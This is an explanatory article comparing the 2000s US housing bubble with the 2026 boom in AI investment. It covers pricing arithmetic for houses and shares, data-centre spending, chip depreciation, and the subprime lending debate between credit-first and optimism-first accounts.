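# The 2000s US Housing Bubble as an Analogy for AI

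## The comparison and the two booms behind it

The US housing bubble was a steep rise in house prices that began in the late 1990s and peaked in 2006. In a bubble, an asset's price is well above what its future income can justify because buyers expect the price to keep rising. When the housing bubble collapsed, a banking crisis followed in 2007 and 2008, and then a recession across much of the world. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones, in *Global Recessions*, identified four global recessions between 1975 and 2009 and judged the last to be the most synchronized across countries and by far the deepest.

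In 2026 investors and economists have been asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do something similar. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, the buildings full of computer chips that run AI systems, and are borrowing a growing share of the money. Some fear that a fall in the value of those companies and buildings would spread the way the fall in house prices did, while others think the similarity is superficial.

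Rich's *The Great Recession* puts the average fall in American home prices at about 30 per cent between the middle of 2006 and the middle of 2009. The houses still provided the same shelter. A lower price doesn't by itself leave a country with fewer or worse homes, and the next buyer saves what the seller loses. Yet by October 2009 one American worker in ten was unemployed.

### The housing boom and bust

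The price of a typical American home more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, the steepest rise the country had recorded, according to Weinberg in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. As prices rose, home construction grew from about 4.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) to about 6.5 per cent, and housing-related work supplied roughly 40 per cent of net new private-sector jobs between 2001 and 2005. Families borrowed to buy homes, and their mortgage debt rose from 61 per cent of GDP in 1998 to 97 per cent in 2006. Part of the increase came from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records or little money to put down.

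The housing market turned slowly. Sales of new homes peaked in July 2005, and by January 2006 builders were starting fewer houses (Goodman and Mance 2011, *Employment loss and the 2007–09 recession*). Prices peaked in mid-2006 on Rich's figures, but on the government index that Weinberg uses, they held up until early 2007 and then fell by over a fifth in four years. During 2007 more borrowers fell behind on their payments, and foreclosures, in which a lender takes the home of an owner who has stopped paying, reached their highest level since records began in the late 1970s. In August 2007 the trouble spread to finance as investors who made short-term loans grew wary of anything connected with subprime mortgages. The recession officially began that December.

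For its first nine months the recession looked fairly ordinary. Employment fell by 1.2 per cent, much as it had in the mild recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy, and the next day the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the insurer AIG. From October 2008 to March 2009 American employers shed an average of 712,000 jobs a month, the worst six months of job losses since 1945.

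By Rich's dating, house prices had been falling for about two years when Lehman failed, and until then the damage to jobs had been modest. Economists still disagree about whether the banks caused the heavier job losses that followed or whether the housing slump would have caused them anyway. A reader's view on this largely determines how frightening the AI comparison looks.

By February 2010 the country had 8.8 million fewer jobs than at its peak. GDP had fallen 4.3 per cent, and the net worth of American households and non-profit organisations had dropped from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their mortgages. The harm went well beyond people who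 had bought or financed overpriced houses. Car and car-parts makers, for instance, cut 35 per cent of their jobs during the recession.

### The AI boom in late 2026

Money in the AI boom flows through a short chain of companies. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop models that answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out longer tasks. The labs rent much of their computing power from the hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Some hyperscalers develop models too. The labs also rent from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power.

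Capital spending is the number to watch. It is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* estimates that the five hyperscalers spent about $380 billion on it in 2025 and will spend roughly double that in 2026. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four besides Oracle spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and the companies' own forecasts for the full year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates that full-year total at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

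Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also runs warehouses, and its cloud-computing arm, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the quarter. The $730 billion total is about 2.4 per cent of America's GDP of around $30 trillion, and some of it is spent abroad. Home building reached about 6.5 per cent of GDP at its height. Including Oracle, the neoclouds and the labs would raise the AI figure somewhat, but the build-out is probably still a good deal smaller, relative to the economy, than home construction was in 2005.

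Capital spending is approaching what the companies can fund from their own cash, though. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, calculates that the five biggest AI spenders put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital spending in 2024, and 95 per cent of it over the latest four quarters. Free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell at Fitzgerald's four companies from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

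The models are clearly useful. Studies of particular tasks consistently find that people work faster with AI, often saving 20 to 50 per cent of their time, according to *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual survey from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Estimates of productivity growth across whole economies are far lower, at under 1 per cent, because firms find it hard to adopt the technology at scale. Customers are also paying for AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could supply. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, took in $16.3 billion in the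 first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Fashion and free-spending customers may explain some of this fourteenfold rise, but they can't explain all of it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, however, reported that Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the same six months. That figure is easy to misread because a net loss can include non-cash accounting items, and Franzen warns that this one "needs unpacking". Anthropic's commitments are harder to dismiss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls the business thriving and puts its commitments at $441 billion, about 27 times its revenue for the half-year.

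Labs have to order computing power before they know how much of it they can sell. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if he bought enough computing power for a trillion dollars of revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could keep the company from going bankrupt. investor.fm's *Today's Market = 1999 Capex + 2008 Credit* quotes his remarks. Meta has a milder version of the problem. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects profits once running costs have fallen by a factor of ten and sales have grown.

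Investors have noticed the gap between demand and profit. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in one day in late October, a loss of $500 billion in market value, just after it announced that its cloud revenue had doubled. Its search business had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and it had burned through $9.1 billion of cash in the quarter.

### Some words from finance

The comparison requires a few financial terms, and buying a house illustrates most of them. Suppose a family buys a home for $300,000, using $30,000 of savings and a $270,000 mortgage. The mortgage is debt, which the family owes with interest whatever happens to the house. The $30,000 is equity, the part of the home's value left for the owner after the debt is paid off. A 10% rise in the price, to $330,000, would double the family's equity, while a 10% fall, to $270,000, would wipe it out.

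Companies work in much the same way. A share is a slice of a company's equity, so shareholders take the first losses and keep any gains left after lenders are paid what they are owed. A bond is a loan that investors can trade with each other, usually with fixed interest and a repayment date.

Many lenders ask for collateral, property they may take and sell if the borrower defaults (fails to pay as promised). Houses make decent collateral because most of them hold their value for decades. Some lenders to AI companies accept chips instead. According to Chicago Booth, faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. The price of insurance against default is a rough gauge of how worried lenders are. Insurance against a default by CoreWeave costs about 12 per cent a year, by Furman's figures. For Oracle it costs about 3 per cent, roughly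 four times the price a year ago.

Leverage is assets divided by the owner's own money. The family in the example has a $300,000 house and $30,000 of equity, so its leverage is 10 to 1. The fall in price that wipes out the owner is one divided by the leverage, which is 10 per cent at 10 to 1 and about 3 per cent at 30 to 1. Any further loss falls on the lender. Furman puts the leverage of the firms that held the risky mortgage assets before 2008 at 30 to 40 times or more, so a fall of about 3 per cent or less in the value of their assets was enough to wipe them out.

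Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of finance stop the whole system from working and so harm people with no stake in the original asset. For example, a bank's losses become systemic if its failure scares other lenders into refusing credit to a sound furniture maker, which then can't pay its workers. If only the bank's shareholders lose money, the loss is not systemic.

The word "bubble" describes an asset's price, not its quality. A house earns rent or saves its owner from paying it, and a data centre earns fees. Either can be well built and fully occupied and still cost far more than those earnings will ever repay. Because nobody can observe future income, people tend to keep arguing about whether a price is a bubble until it bursts, and sometimes for years afterwards.

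### The analogy in four claims

With those terms in hand, the comparison between housing then and AI now comes down to four claims:

1. The asset is sound. American houses stayed habitable through the crash, and data centres and AI models would go on working through one too.
2. Its price may not be. Buyers paid more for houses than the houses' use could justify, and investors may be doing the same with AI companies and the buildings and chips behind them.
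3. Financial claims on the asset multiply the loss. Loans, and securities built on those loans, turned a fall in house prices into a much larger failure of finance, and the debt behind AI could do likewise.
4. Outsiders pay. People who never bought an overpriced house lost their jobs and savings, and people who have never bought an AI share could lose theirs.

Each of these could be true or false largely independently. If AI earns enough to justify what investors are paying, there will be no large loss to amplify. AI shares could also halve while most of the debt is still repaid, because the owner of a data centre with a solvent tenant can keep paying lenders when the stock market falls.

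The best-known statement of the analogy is probably by the Bloomberg columnist John Authers, who wrote in July, "For houses then, read data centers now", though he thought it hyperbole to predict a full repeat of 2008 (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The economist Dean Baker's *The AI Bubble, Like the Housing Bubble, Is a Big Problem* is blunter. It argues that inflated prices did the damage last time and will do it again, calls the financial crisis a "sidebar", and rejects more complicated accounts. The BIS thinks rising debt among AI companies could amplify a bust and cause a wider freeze in lending to companies. The most prominent doubter is Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He expects that investors would lose heavily in an AI bust, but that it probably wouldn't become another 2008 because lenders to AI companies are already nervous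 and charging higher interest for the risk.

Many people would rather compare AI with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors bid up the shares of internet companies until the market crashed in 2000. The IMF economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas hears "echoes" of it in today's investment, according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*. Both booms involve a new technology, soaring shares and a rush to build ahead of demand. As Authers notes, this is the more comforting parallel, because the recession that followed was mild and the internet still changed the world. Someone who accepts it can believe that AI works and that its shares are overpriced, yet expect shareholders to bear most of the losses.

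## A useful asset and the price put on it

American house prices fell by about 30 per cent in three years, although the houses had hardly changed. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen, and much the same arithmetic applies to shares in a technology company.

### Pricing a house

A house earns its owner a rent even if the owner lives in it, because the owner would otherwise have to rent somewhere similar. Owning also has a yearly cost, which economists call the user cost and express as a percentage of the price. It equals mortgage interest (or the return the owner gives up by keeping savings in the house) plus property tax and upkeep, minus the yearly rise in value the owner expects. If interest is 6 per cent, tax 1 per cent and upkeep 2 per cent, and the buyer expects the price to rise 4 per cent a year, the user cost is 6 + 1 + 2 − 4, or 5 per cent.

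When owning costs less than renting, people buy, and they bid the price up until the two cost the same. That gives:

price = yearly rent / user cost

A house that would rent for $20,000 a year should therefore sell for $20,000 / 0.05, or $400,000. If buyers then expect prices to rise 3 per cent a year instead of 4, the user cost goes up to 6 per cent and the price falls by a sixth, to about $333,000. The house would still rent for $20,000 and be just as good to live in. If buyers stopped expecting any rise at all, the user cost would be 9 per cent and the price about $222,000.

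Interest rates affect house prices through the same calculation. A cut from 6 to 5 per cent lowers the user cost to 4 per cent and raises the price to $500,000. Prices can therefore soar for good reasons, such as a lasting fall in borrowing costs. They can also soar because they soared last year and buyers expect more of the same, which is a bubble. The two are hard to tell apart at the time because over-optimistic buyers bid prices up, which for a while produces the rise they expected.

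### Were the houses sound?

The rent component of the US consumer price index was higher in 2010 than in 2006, so tenants on average paid no less for the use of a home after the crash than before it.

The exception is that builders had put up too many houses, many of them in the wrong places. They started about 2.1 million homes in 2005 and only about 550,000 in 2009, according to the Census Bureau. By 2008 nearly 3 per cent of homes meant for owners rather than renters stood empty and for sale, compared with the usual figure of under 2 per cent. The excess was roughly a million houses, many of them around Las Vegas and Phoenix and in Florida and inland California. An empty house on the edge of Las Vegas was no use to anyone in 2009, however well built it was. Prices fell by about 60 per cent from their peak in Las Vegas but by only about a tenth in Dallas, so the national figure is an average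 of very different local declines.

The spare houses eventually filled up. In October 2020, the economist Scott Sumner pointed out on Econlib that house prices, after inflation, were within 1 per cent of their 2006 peak, and they passed it soon afterwards. He concluded that it is no longer clear that houses were overvalued in 2006. He argued that lower interest rates and local opposition to new building may justify permanently higher prices, and that tighter lending and a collapse in national spending may have caused the slump.

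A reader objected in the comments that if the peak price was about right, the price a few years later must have been far too low, and believers in rational markets have to explain that too. Sumner replied that shocks move prices both ways, and that anyone alleging a bubble has to show which price was wrong.

The user-cost formula suggests another problem with his argument. If a house takes 14 years to regain its original price after inflation, its price has grown only as fast as inflation, which was a little under 2 per cent a year. The buyer in the example paid $400,000 because they expected 4 per cent growth. At 2 per cent, the user cost would have been 7 per cent and the house worth about $286,000. Mortgage rates also roughly halved between 2006 and 2020, which should have pushed prices up a good deal regardless of the buyers' foresight. The recovery is decent evidence that American houses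 were worth having, but much weaker evidence that they were worth what people paid.

*The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight* (2024), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade, estimates the long-run price growth that each city's fundamentals (local incomes, amenities and limits on building) would justify, and compares it with what prices did. Cities with stronger fundamentals had bigger booms, deeper busts, more foreclosures and stronger rebounds, and their prices grew more over the whole period from 1997 to 2019. This pattern would be hard to explain if mania alone had caused the boom.

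They argue that certain cities really were becoming more valuable, and that buyers noticed this and extrapolated too far. When buyers began to correct themselves, prices fell, and lenders put large numbers of foreclosed homes on the market, which drove prices below the level that the fundamentals supported. Prices then recovered. In their model, a single real improvement is enough to produce the boom, the bust and the rebound.

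If they are right, 2006 was a bubble in a qualified sense. Prices had run ahead of any reasonable forecast of rents, but by less than the later fall suggests, because foreclosures caused part of that fall. Their evidence probably explains why prices rose more in some cities than others better than it explains the rise in the national average, since cheap borrowing could have raised prices everywhere at once.

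Others see no need for the qualification. Jeremy Grantham is an investor who made his name betting against bubbles. In *Valuing AI* (2026), he calls an asset a bubble when its price is two standard deviations above its long-run trend, which should happen only rarely. By his estimate, American housing in 2006 was three standard deviations above trend, the most extreme case in any important American asset. They disagree because Grantham measures from the old trend, while Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors think the trend had shifted upwards.

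Their account is probably more worrying than Grantham's for the comparison with AI. Grantham's account leaves room to hope that a boom based on real improvement is safer. But on their account the housing boom was based on real improvement, and the banks failed anyway. House prices had returned to their old level by 2020, too late to help Lehman Brothers in 2008.

### Pricing a company

A share is worth the payouts that its owner can expect, and for a company whose payouts grow at a steady rate the formula is:

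price = next year's payout / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth they expect in the payout. With r at 8 per cent and g at 5, the price is 1 / 0.03, or about 33 times the payout. If g falls to 4 per cent, the price falls to 25 times the payout. The company loses a quarter of its value because investors expect long-run growth to be one point lower, even though its business this year has not changed.

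Expected growth affects a company's price the way expected appreciation affects a house's. The closer the growth rate, g, is to the discount rate, r, the more the price reacts to a change in g. With a discount rate of 8 per cent, a drop in g from 5 per cent to 4 takes the price from about 33 times the payout to 25, a loss of 25 per cent. For a slow-growing company, a drop from 1 per cent to zero takes it from about 14 times the payout to 12.5, half the percentage loss. The prices of fast-growing companies are therefore likely to swing widely even if everyone behaves sensibly.

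No company can outgrow the whole economy for ever, so analysts forecast each of the next ten years or so and apply the formula only to what comes after. For an AI lab that loses money today, nearly all of the value comes from that last step. A company that investors expect to be worth $1 trillion in ten years is worth about $463 billion now if they require a return of 8 per cent a year. If they become nervous and require 12 per cent, it is worth about $322 billion, even though the forecast has not changed.

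### What investors have been paying for AI

Revenue is growing extremely fast at the labs, the cloud companies and their suppliers. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, report that Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Nvidia's sales are other companies' capital spending, so they show how much those companies are investing in AI, which may differ a lot from how much they will earn from it.

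How expensive the shares are depends on the profits used to measure them. One widely used measure, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), divides the price of the American stock market by its average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Grantham's co-author Edward Chancellor, a historian of speculation, puts the ratio's average since 1880 at 17.6. It reached 43.5 in early 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom. It was about 27 at the start of 2007, on the eve of the financial crisis, and 40 in January 2026.

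Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, prefers to compare the total value of American shares with GDP, because this doesn't require forecasting AI's profits. At the end of September, the ratio was well above its dot-com peak. Companies tied to AI made up almost half the value of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the ratio's rise over the past few years.

Ratios based on expected profits look far less alarming. Before this autumn's falls, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, traded at 26 times its projected profits, compared with more than 80 times at the height of the dot-com boom, according to The Wealth Advisor. The economist Josh Bivens also finds that technology shares have outpaced the rest of the market by less than they had in 2000. Menzie Chinn noted in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that by 20 November the ratios for the "Magnificent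 7", giant technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, had fallen a long way, though the CAPE was still very high.

Both kinds of ratio can be accurate and still give opposite impressions of how expensive shares are. The CAPE includes profits from before the AI boom, when they were lower, while a ratio based on forecast profits does not. If today's profits last, the CAPE makes shares look more expensive than they are, but if they don't, the forecast-based ratio makes shares look cheaper than they are.

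Chancellor, citing the strategist Gerard Minack, gives a reason to doubt that these profits will last. When a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, the seller reports the whole $60 billion as sales at once, while the buyer reports a cost of $10 billion a year. Total profits therefore jump in the year of the purchase. If the buying stops, the sellers lose that revenue while the buyers go on recording $10 billion a year in costs. Forecasts that extrapolate from the buying years will then turn out much too high, which makes the ratio of 26 somewhat less reassuring.

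### How far shares could fall

Between 6 October and 20 November the Nasdaq fell 18 per cent, the S&P 500 fell 12 per cent, and investors lost close to $10 trillion, according to *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* (Kotlikoff, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the sharper drops followed the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. AI models kept improving throughout the decline.

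In a post of 15 November, Jason Furman estimated that if AI is a bubble about to burst, the S&P 500 would fall 25 per cent in his central case and 35 per cent in a more pessimistic one. He regards a 50 per cent drop as possible but very unlikely. These figures come from a Chinese news brief, 每经网's *前白宫经济顾问警告：若AI泡沫破裂，标普500或下跌25%* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics thinks a fall is more likely than Furman does, but expects a smaller one. It expects the index to end 2027 about 17 per cent below its October peak, according to Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*.

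In the share formula, a price of 33 times the payout falls by 25 per cent if investors cut their long-run growth forecast from 5 per cent to 4. To halve the price, they would have to cut the forecast to 2 per cent, demand a much higher return, or do some of each. That would be a large change in how investors see the whole American market, but it has happened before, when the S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002.

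Furman thinks a repeat on that scale is unlikely because today's prices are not obviously detached from reality. He grants that shares are more expensive than in 2007, but says much of the build-out rests on revenue companies already collect. He is also unsure that AI is a bubble, and points out that smartphones and jet aircraft turned out not to be bubbles.

### Usefulness and profit

Furman has elsewhere distinguished a technology bubble from a valuation bubble. Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits from Bloomberg’s Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A* brought the distinction to a wider audience. Few serious people still think AI is a technology bubble, meaning that it will prove useless. The argument is over whether the companies investors have bought will be the ones to profit from AI.

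Krugman, who identified the housing bubble in 2005, is somewhat less confident that AI is a bubble, but he thinks it probably is. He allows that AI could raise profits by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital or by speeding up economic growth, though productivity is so far growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. But high share prices make sense only if today's leading AI companies keep those profits, and he doubts that they can. Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run, and these do most of what the best models do at a fraction of the cost. He writes that investors have been pricing the leaders as future Microsofts, when they may end up like WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002.

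The internet is the obvious precedent. In an earlier post, Krugman estimated that the technology surge of 1995 to 2005 added perhaps 10 per cent to American GDP. Even that enormous gain did not justify the prices investors paid for technology shares in 1999.

In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, Furman made a better case for a bubble than its believers usually do. Google and Facebook grew dominant because everyone had to use the same service, but AI users can switch from one company's model to another's in minutes. A customer with a high bill can even get instructions from Claude, Anthropic's model, for moving to ChatGPT. And as models improve, last year's is good enough for most purposes, just as most drivers don't need a racing car. This is good for users, but it makes it harder for AI companies to charge high prices.

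He then gave two reasons for not acting on the argument. The first is that he called Tesla a bubble in 2017, because investors valued it above Ford and General Motors though it made only a tiny fraction as many cars, and its shares have since risen about 2,000 per cent. The second is what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". Suppose a lab has a 5 per cent chance of one day being worth $20 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring the wait, a fair price is 5 per cent of $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. An investor who pays that price has a 95 per cent chance of losing everything, but a loss would not mean the investor had made a mistake.

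This defence could justify almost any price. It would have excused most of the dot-com companies, and a crash wouldn't refute it. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers and took part in the same conversation, compares what the hyperscalers and labs are spending with any plausible forecast of their earnings. He finds a large gap and concludes that this is probably a bubble. Unlike the defence, his argument can be tested, because it will prove wrong if earnings catch up.

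Wang and Chen propose to settle the matter by combining several methods. They first split a price into a fundamental part, which future income justifies, and a bubble part, which people pay only because they hope to sell to someone else. The bubble part has to keep growing to attract buyers. If investors require a return of 8 per cent a year and think the bubble part has a one-in-ten chance of vanishing each year, it has to grow by 20 per cent in every year that it survives, since 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. A bubble that investors suspect might burst should therefore grow faster than one they expect to last.

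Several of their proposed tests look for that acceleration. One checks statistically whether a price climbs faster the higher it gets. Another fits a curve that grows at an accelerating rate, with increasingly rapid oscillations, and estimates when it must break. They admit that these tests are weakened by the fact that a young company's real revenue can accelerate too, as Anthropic's has. So they would also estimate each company's fundamental value, measure hype and share issuance, check how exposed each firm really is to AI, and test whether its capital spending can pay for itself.

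They propose these tests as a research plan but ran none of them. From other people's evidence as of May 2026, they judge that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think the big chip and cloud companies have substantial support from actual sales, and that the weak spots are the highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects.

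Sorting the industry by layer is sensible, and the conclusion may well be right. But it is fairly hard to refute, because "localized" could describe almost any outcome short of a total crash. The layers also depend on one another. The chip companies' solid sales come from a small number of big customers, including labs that Wang and Chen consider fragile.

### Chips age and data centres need tenants

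The housing analogy is weakest on the physical asset. A house lasts for decades, so one that sat empty in Las Vegas could still house a family later, whereas better chips replace existing ones within a few years.

In Wang and Chen's test, whether the spending pays depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. In a simplified form, each year's revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus the return investors require. Take $30 billion of equipment, running costs of $2 billion a year and a required return of 8 per cent. If the equipment lasts six years, the owner needs revenue of 5 + 2 + 2.4, or $9.4 billion a year. If it lasts three, the owner needs 10 + 2 + 2.4, or $14.4 billion.

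Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Chancellor notes that Google and Microsoft raised the assumed life of their servers and chips from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta from three to five and a half, which increased their reported profits. He suspects that chips are in fact losing their usefulness faster. But old chips can still do simpler work, and while customers want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply, almost any working chip will be used. The six-year assumption won't be properly tested until supply catches up with demand.

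The dot-com boom produced a milder version of the problem. Telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. The companies built too much cable and many went bankrupt, but much of the cable was still usable when the traffic arrived. Data-centre chips from 2026 will probably be close to scrap by the time a comparable glut clears. The buildings and their connections to the power grid should hold their value better.

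A data centre also needs a particular kind of tenant. A house can be sold or let to any of thousands of families nearby if the price is low enough. Few companies want a building full of AI chips, and several of them are building their own. Wang and Chen add that AI work may move to other regions, leaving a data centre with a useful life shorter than the term of the loans that paid for it. These risks matter to lenders that have accepted chips as collateral.

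The other difference is that AI keeps changing. A house was as useful in 2012 as in 2006, so its owner had only the price to worry about. A better chip or a more efficient model makes AI more useful but can also make existing ones worth less. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, customers may use enough more of it to keep the data centres full, or they may just pay less. It is hard to say in advance which will happen.

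Shareholders can therefore be right about the technology, and even choose a company that survives, and still lose most of their money. Amazon's shares fell by over 90 per cent in the dot-com crash before the company became worth nearly $2.5 trillion. Cisco, the leading supplier of internet equipment and briefly the most valuable company in the world, took about 25 years to regain its peak share price, even though internet traffic grew every year.

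## When finance creates the demand that justifies it

In both pricing formulas, a buyer who expects faster growth will pay more today, but the buyer still needs the money. During the housing boom, lenders lent more freely as prices rose, and their lending helped prices rise further. Some of the money now going into AI comes from companies whose own sales depend on how the recipients spend it.

### How lending and house prices fed each other

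If a lender lets a family that earns $5,000 a month spend 30 per cent of its income on a mortgage, the family can pay $1,500 a month. At an interest rate of 6 per cent over 30 years, that supports a loan of about $250,000. If the lender raises the limit to 40 per cent, the family can borrow about $334,000 and bid a third more for a house, even though its income hasn't changed.

A bigger loan helps one family outbid others for a house, but if every family gets one and builders can't add houses quickly, they all bid up the same houses. Higher prices then make the earlier loans look safe, because a borrower who loses a job can sell for more than the debt or refinance by taking out a new mortgage to pay off the old one. Few borrowers default, so lenders conclude that they have been too strict and relax their terms again, and the next families bid even more.

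*The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008) explains how subprime lenders built this loop into the loan itself. The borrower paid a high but manageable interest rate for two or three years. The rate then jumped, which more or less forced the borrower to refinance. The lender expected the house to have gained value by then, and could decide whether to offer a new loan. Gorton wrote that such lenders are "only safe if they believe that house prices will go up", though they are safe only if prices do go up. Lenders made about $1.2 trillion of subprime loans in 2005 and 2006.

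Suppose a subprime borrower buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 mortgage. If prices rise 10 per cent a year for two years, the house is worth $242,000, the debt is 79 per cent of its value, and other lenders will gladly refinance the loan. If prices stay flat, the loan can fail even though the house has lost no value. The debt is still 95 per cent of the value, so a cautious lender will refuse to refinance it, and selling would leave the borrower with $188,000 after fees of 6 per cent, which is $2,000 less than the debt.

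During the boom, Lehman Brothers' analysts estimated how losses on subprime loans would depend on house prices. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reviews their forecasts in a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*. The analysts expected losses of 11.1 per cent on a typical pool of subprime loans if house prices stopped rising, and 17.1 per cent if prices fell 5 per cent a year. They labelled these cases "pessimistic" and "meltdown", and gave them very little weight, according to the extract on Econlib (2013). By 2012 the expected loss on loans from the second half of 2005 was about 22 per cent, roughly what Lehman's table implied for the fall in prices that had occurred by then.

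The jump in interest rates mattered less than Gorton's description might suggest. Foote and colleagues followed subprime loans with a two-year starter rate. For loans made in January 2005, the rate rose from 7.5 to 11.4 per cent after two years, but defaults did not increase. Loans made in January 2007 defaulted most often, even though their rate never rose, because market rates had fallen. House prices kept rising for more than a year after the 2005 loans were made, but for almost no time after the 2007 loans. Across all mortgages, 84 per cent of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 still had their original monthly payment when they first missed one.

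### Credit first or optimism first

Economists have argued for nearly two decades about whether this loop began when lenders loosened credit and pushed prices up, or when people came to expect higher prices and lenders went along with them.

Mian and Sufi's *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* makes the classic case that credit drove the boom. It compares ZIP codes (American postcodes) within the same county or metropolitan area, and calls a ZIP code subprime if an unusually large share of its residents had poor credit scores in 1996, well before the boom. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew more than twice as fast in subprime ZIP codes as in prime ones, although incomes there were growing more slowly or falling. In the 18 years studied, this was the only period when lending grew fastest where incomes grew slowest. After 2006, default rates rose more than three times as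 much in the subprime ZIP codes.

Lenders also turned down fewer applicants from those places and charged subprime borrowers a smaller premium over prime ones even as the loans became riskier. If the borrowers had simply wanted more debt, the premium should have risen.

Mian and Sufi then tried to rule out optimism about house prices as the cause of the growth in subprime lending. In places such as Wichita, Kansas, builders have plenty of land, so rising demand leads to new houses and prices stay close to the cost of construction. Lenders there had little reason to expect a price boom, but subprime lending still expanded.

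This is good evidence that lenders had reasons to loosen credit other than local house prices, provided they knew that Wichita was different. A lender that applied one national forecast to every town would have loosened credit there anyway. The test also can't show that easy credit raised prices, since Wichita had no price boom.

Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2014), in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, looked at borrowers instead of neighbourhoods and found that lending rose at all levels of income and credit score. Among loans made in 2003, borrowers with credit scores below 660 accounted for 71 per cent of the dollars in default three years later. Among loans made in 2006, their share was 39 per cent, while the share owed by borrowers with scores above 720 had risen from 9 to 23 per cent. Middle-class people had bought homes as prices rose and defaulted when prices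 fell.

The two camps measure income differently. Mian and Sufi took average incomes from tax records, which cover everyone in a ZIP code, while Adelino and colleagues also used the incomes that buyers gave on their mortgage applications. The World Economic Forum's *The role of mortgage fraud in the financial crisis* (2015) explains that lending and income move in opposite directions when income comes from tax records, but together when it comes from applications. This could mean that the buyers really were richer than their neighbours, or that they or their brokers lied about their incomes.

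Adelino and colleagues accept that some lied, but they calculate that known exaggeration is far too small to explain the gap, since buyers earned about twice as much as the average resident even before the boom. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because exaggeration that grew over time would still inflate the growth in income. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Their findings held in areas where most loans had to meet the stricter standards of the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and the average mortgage grew in line with income even when income was measured from tax records. Mian and Sufi's pattern came from the number of mortgages, which grew faster where incomes grew slowly.

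However, knowing who defaulted isn't enough to establish what raised prices. Subprime buyers could have bid up house prices across a whole city, and prime borrowers who bought at the peak would then have lost money when that bidding stopped. Adelino and colleagues allow for this possibility.

Foote and colleagues think optimism about house prices drove the lending. The loans with low starter rates or little paperwork that people blame for the crisis had existed for years without causing one. The firms that packaged the mortgages also kept much of the risk themselves and nearly failed, which suggests they didn't know the loans were bad. If everyone expected prices to keep rising, a loan to a weak borrower was a reasonable bet, because the house would cover the debt.

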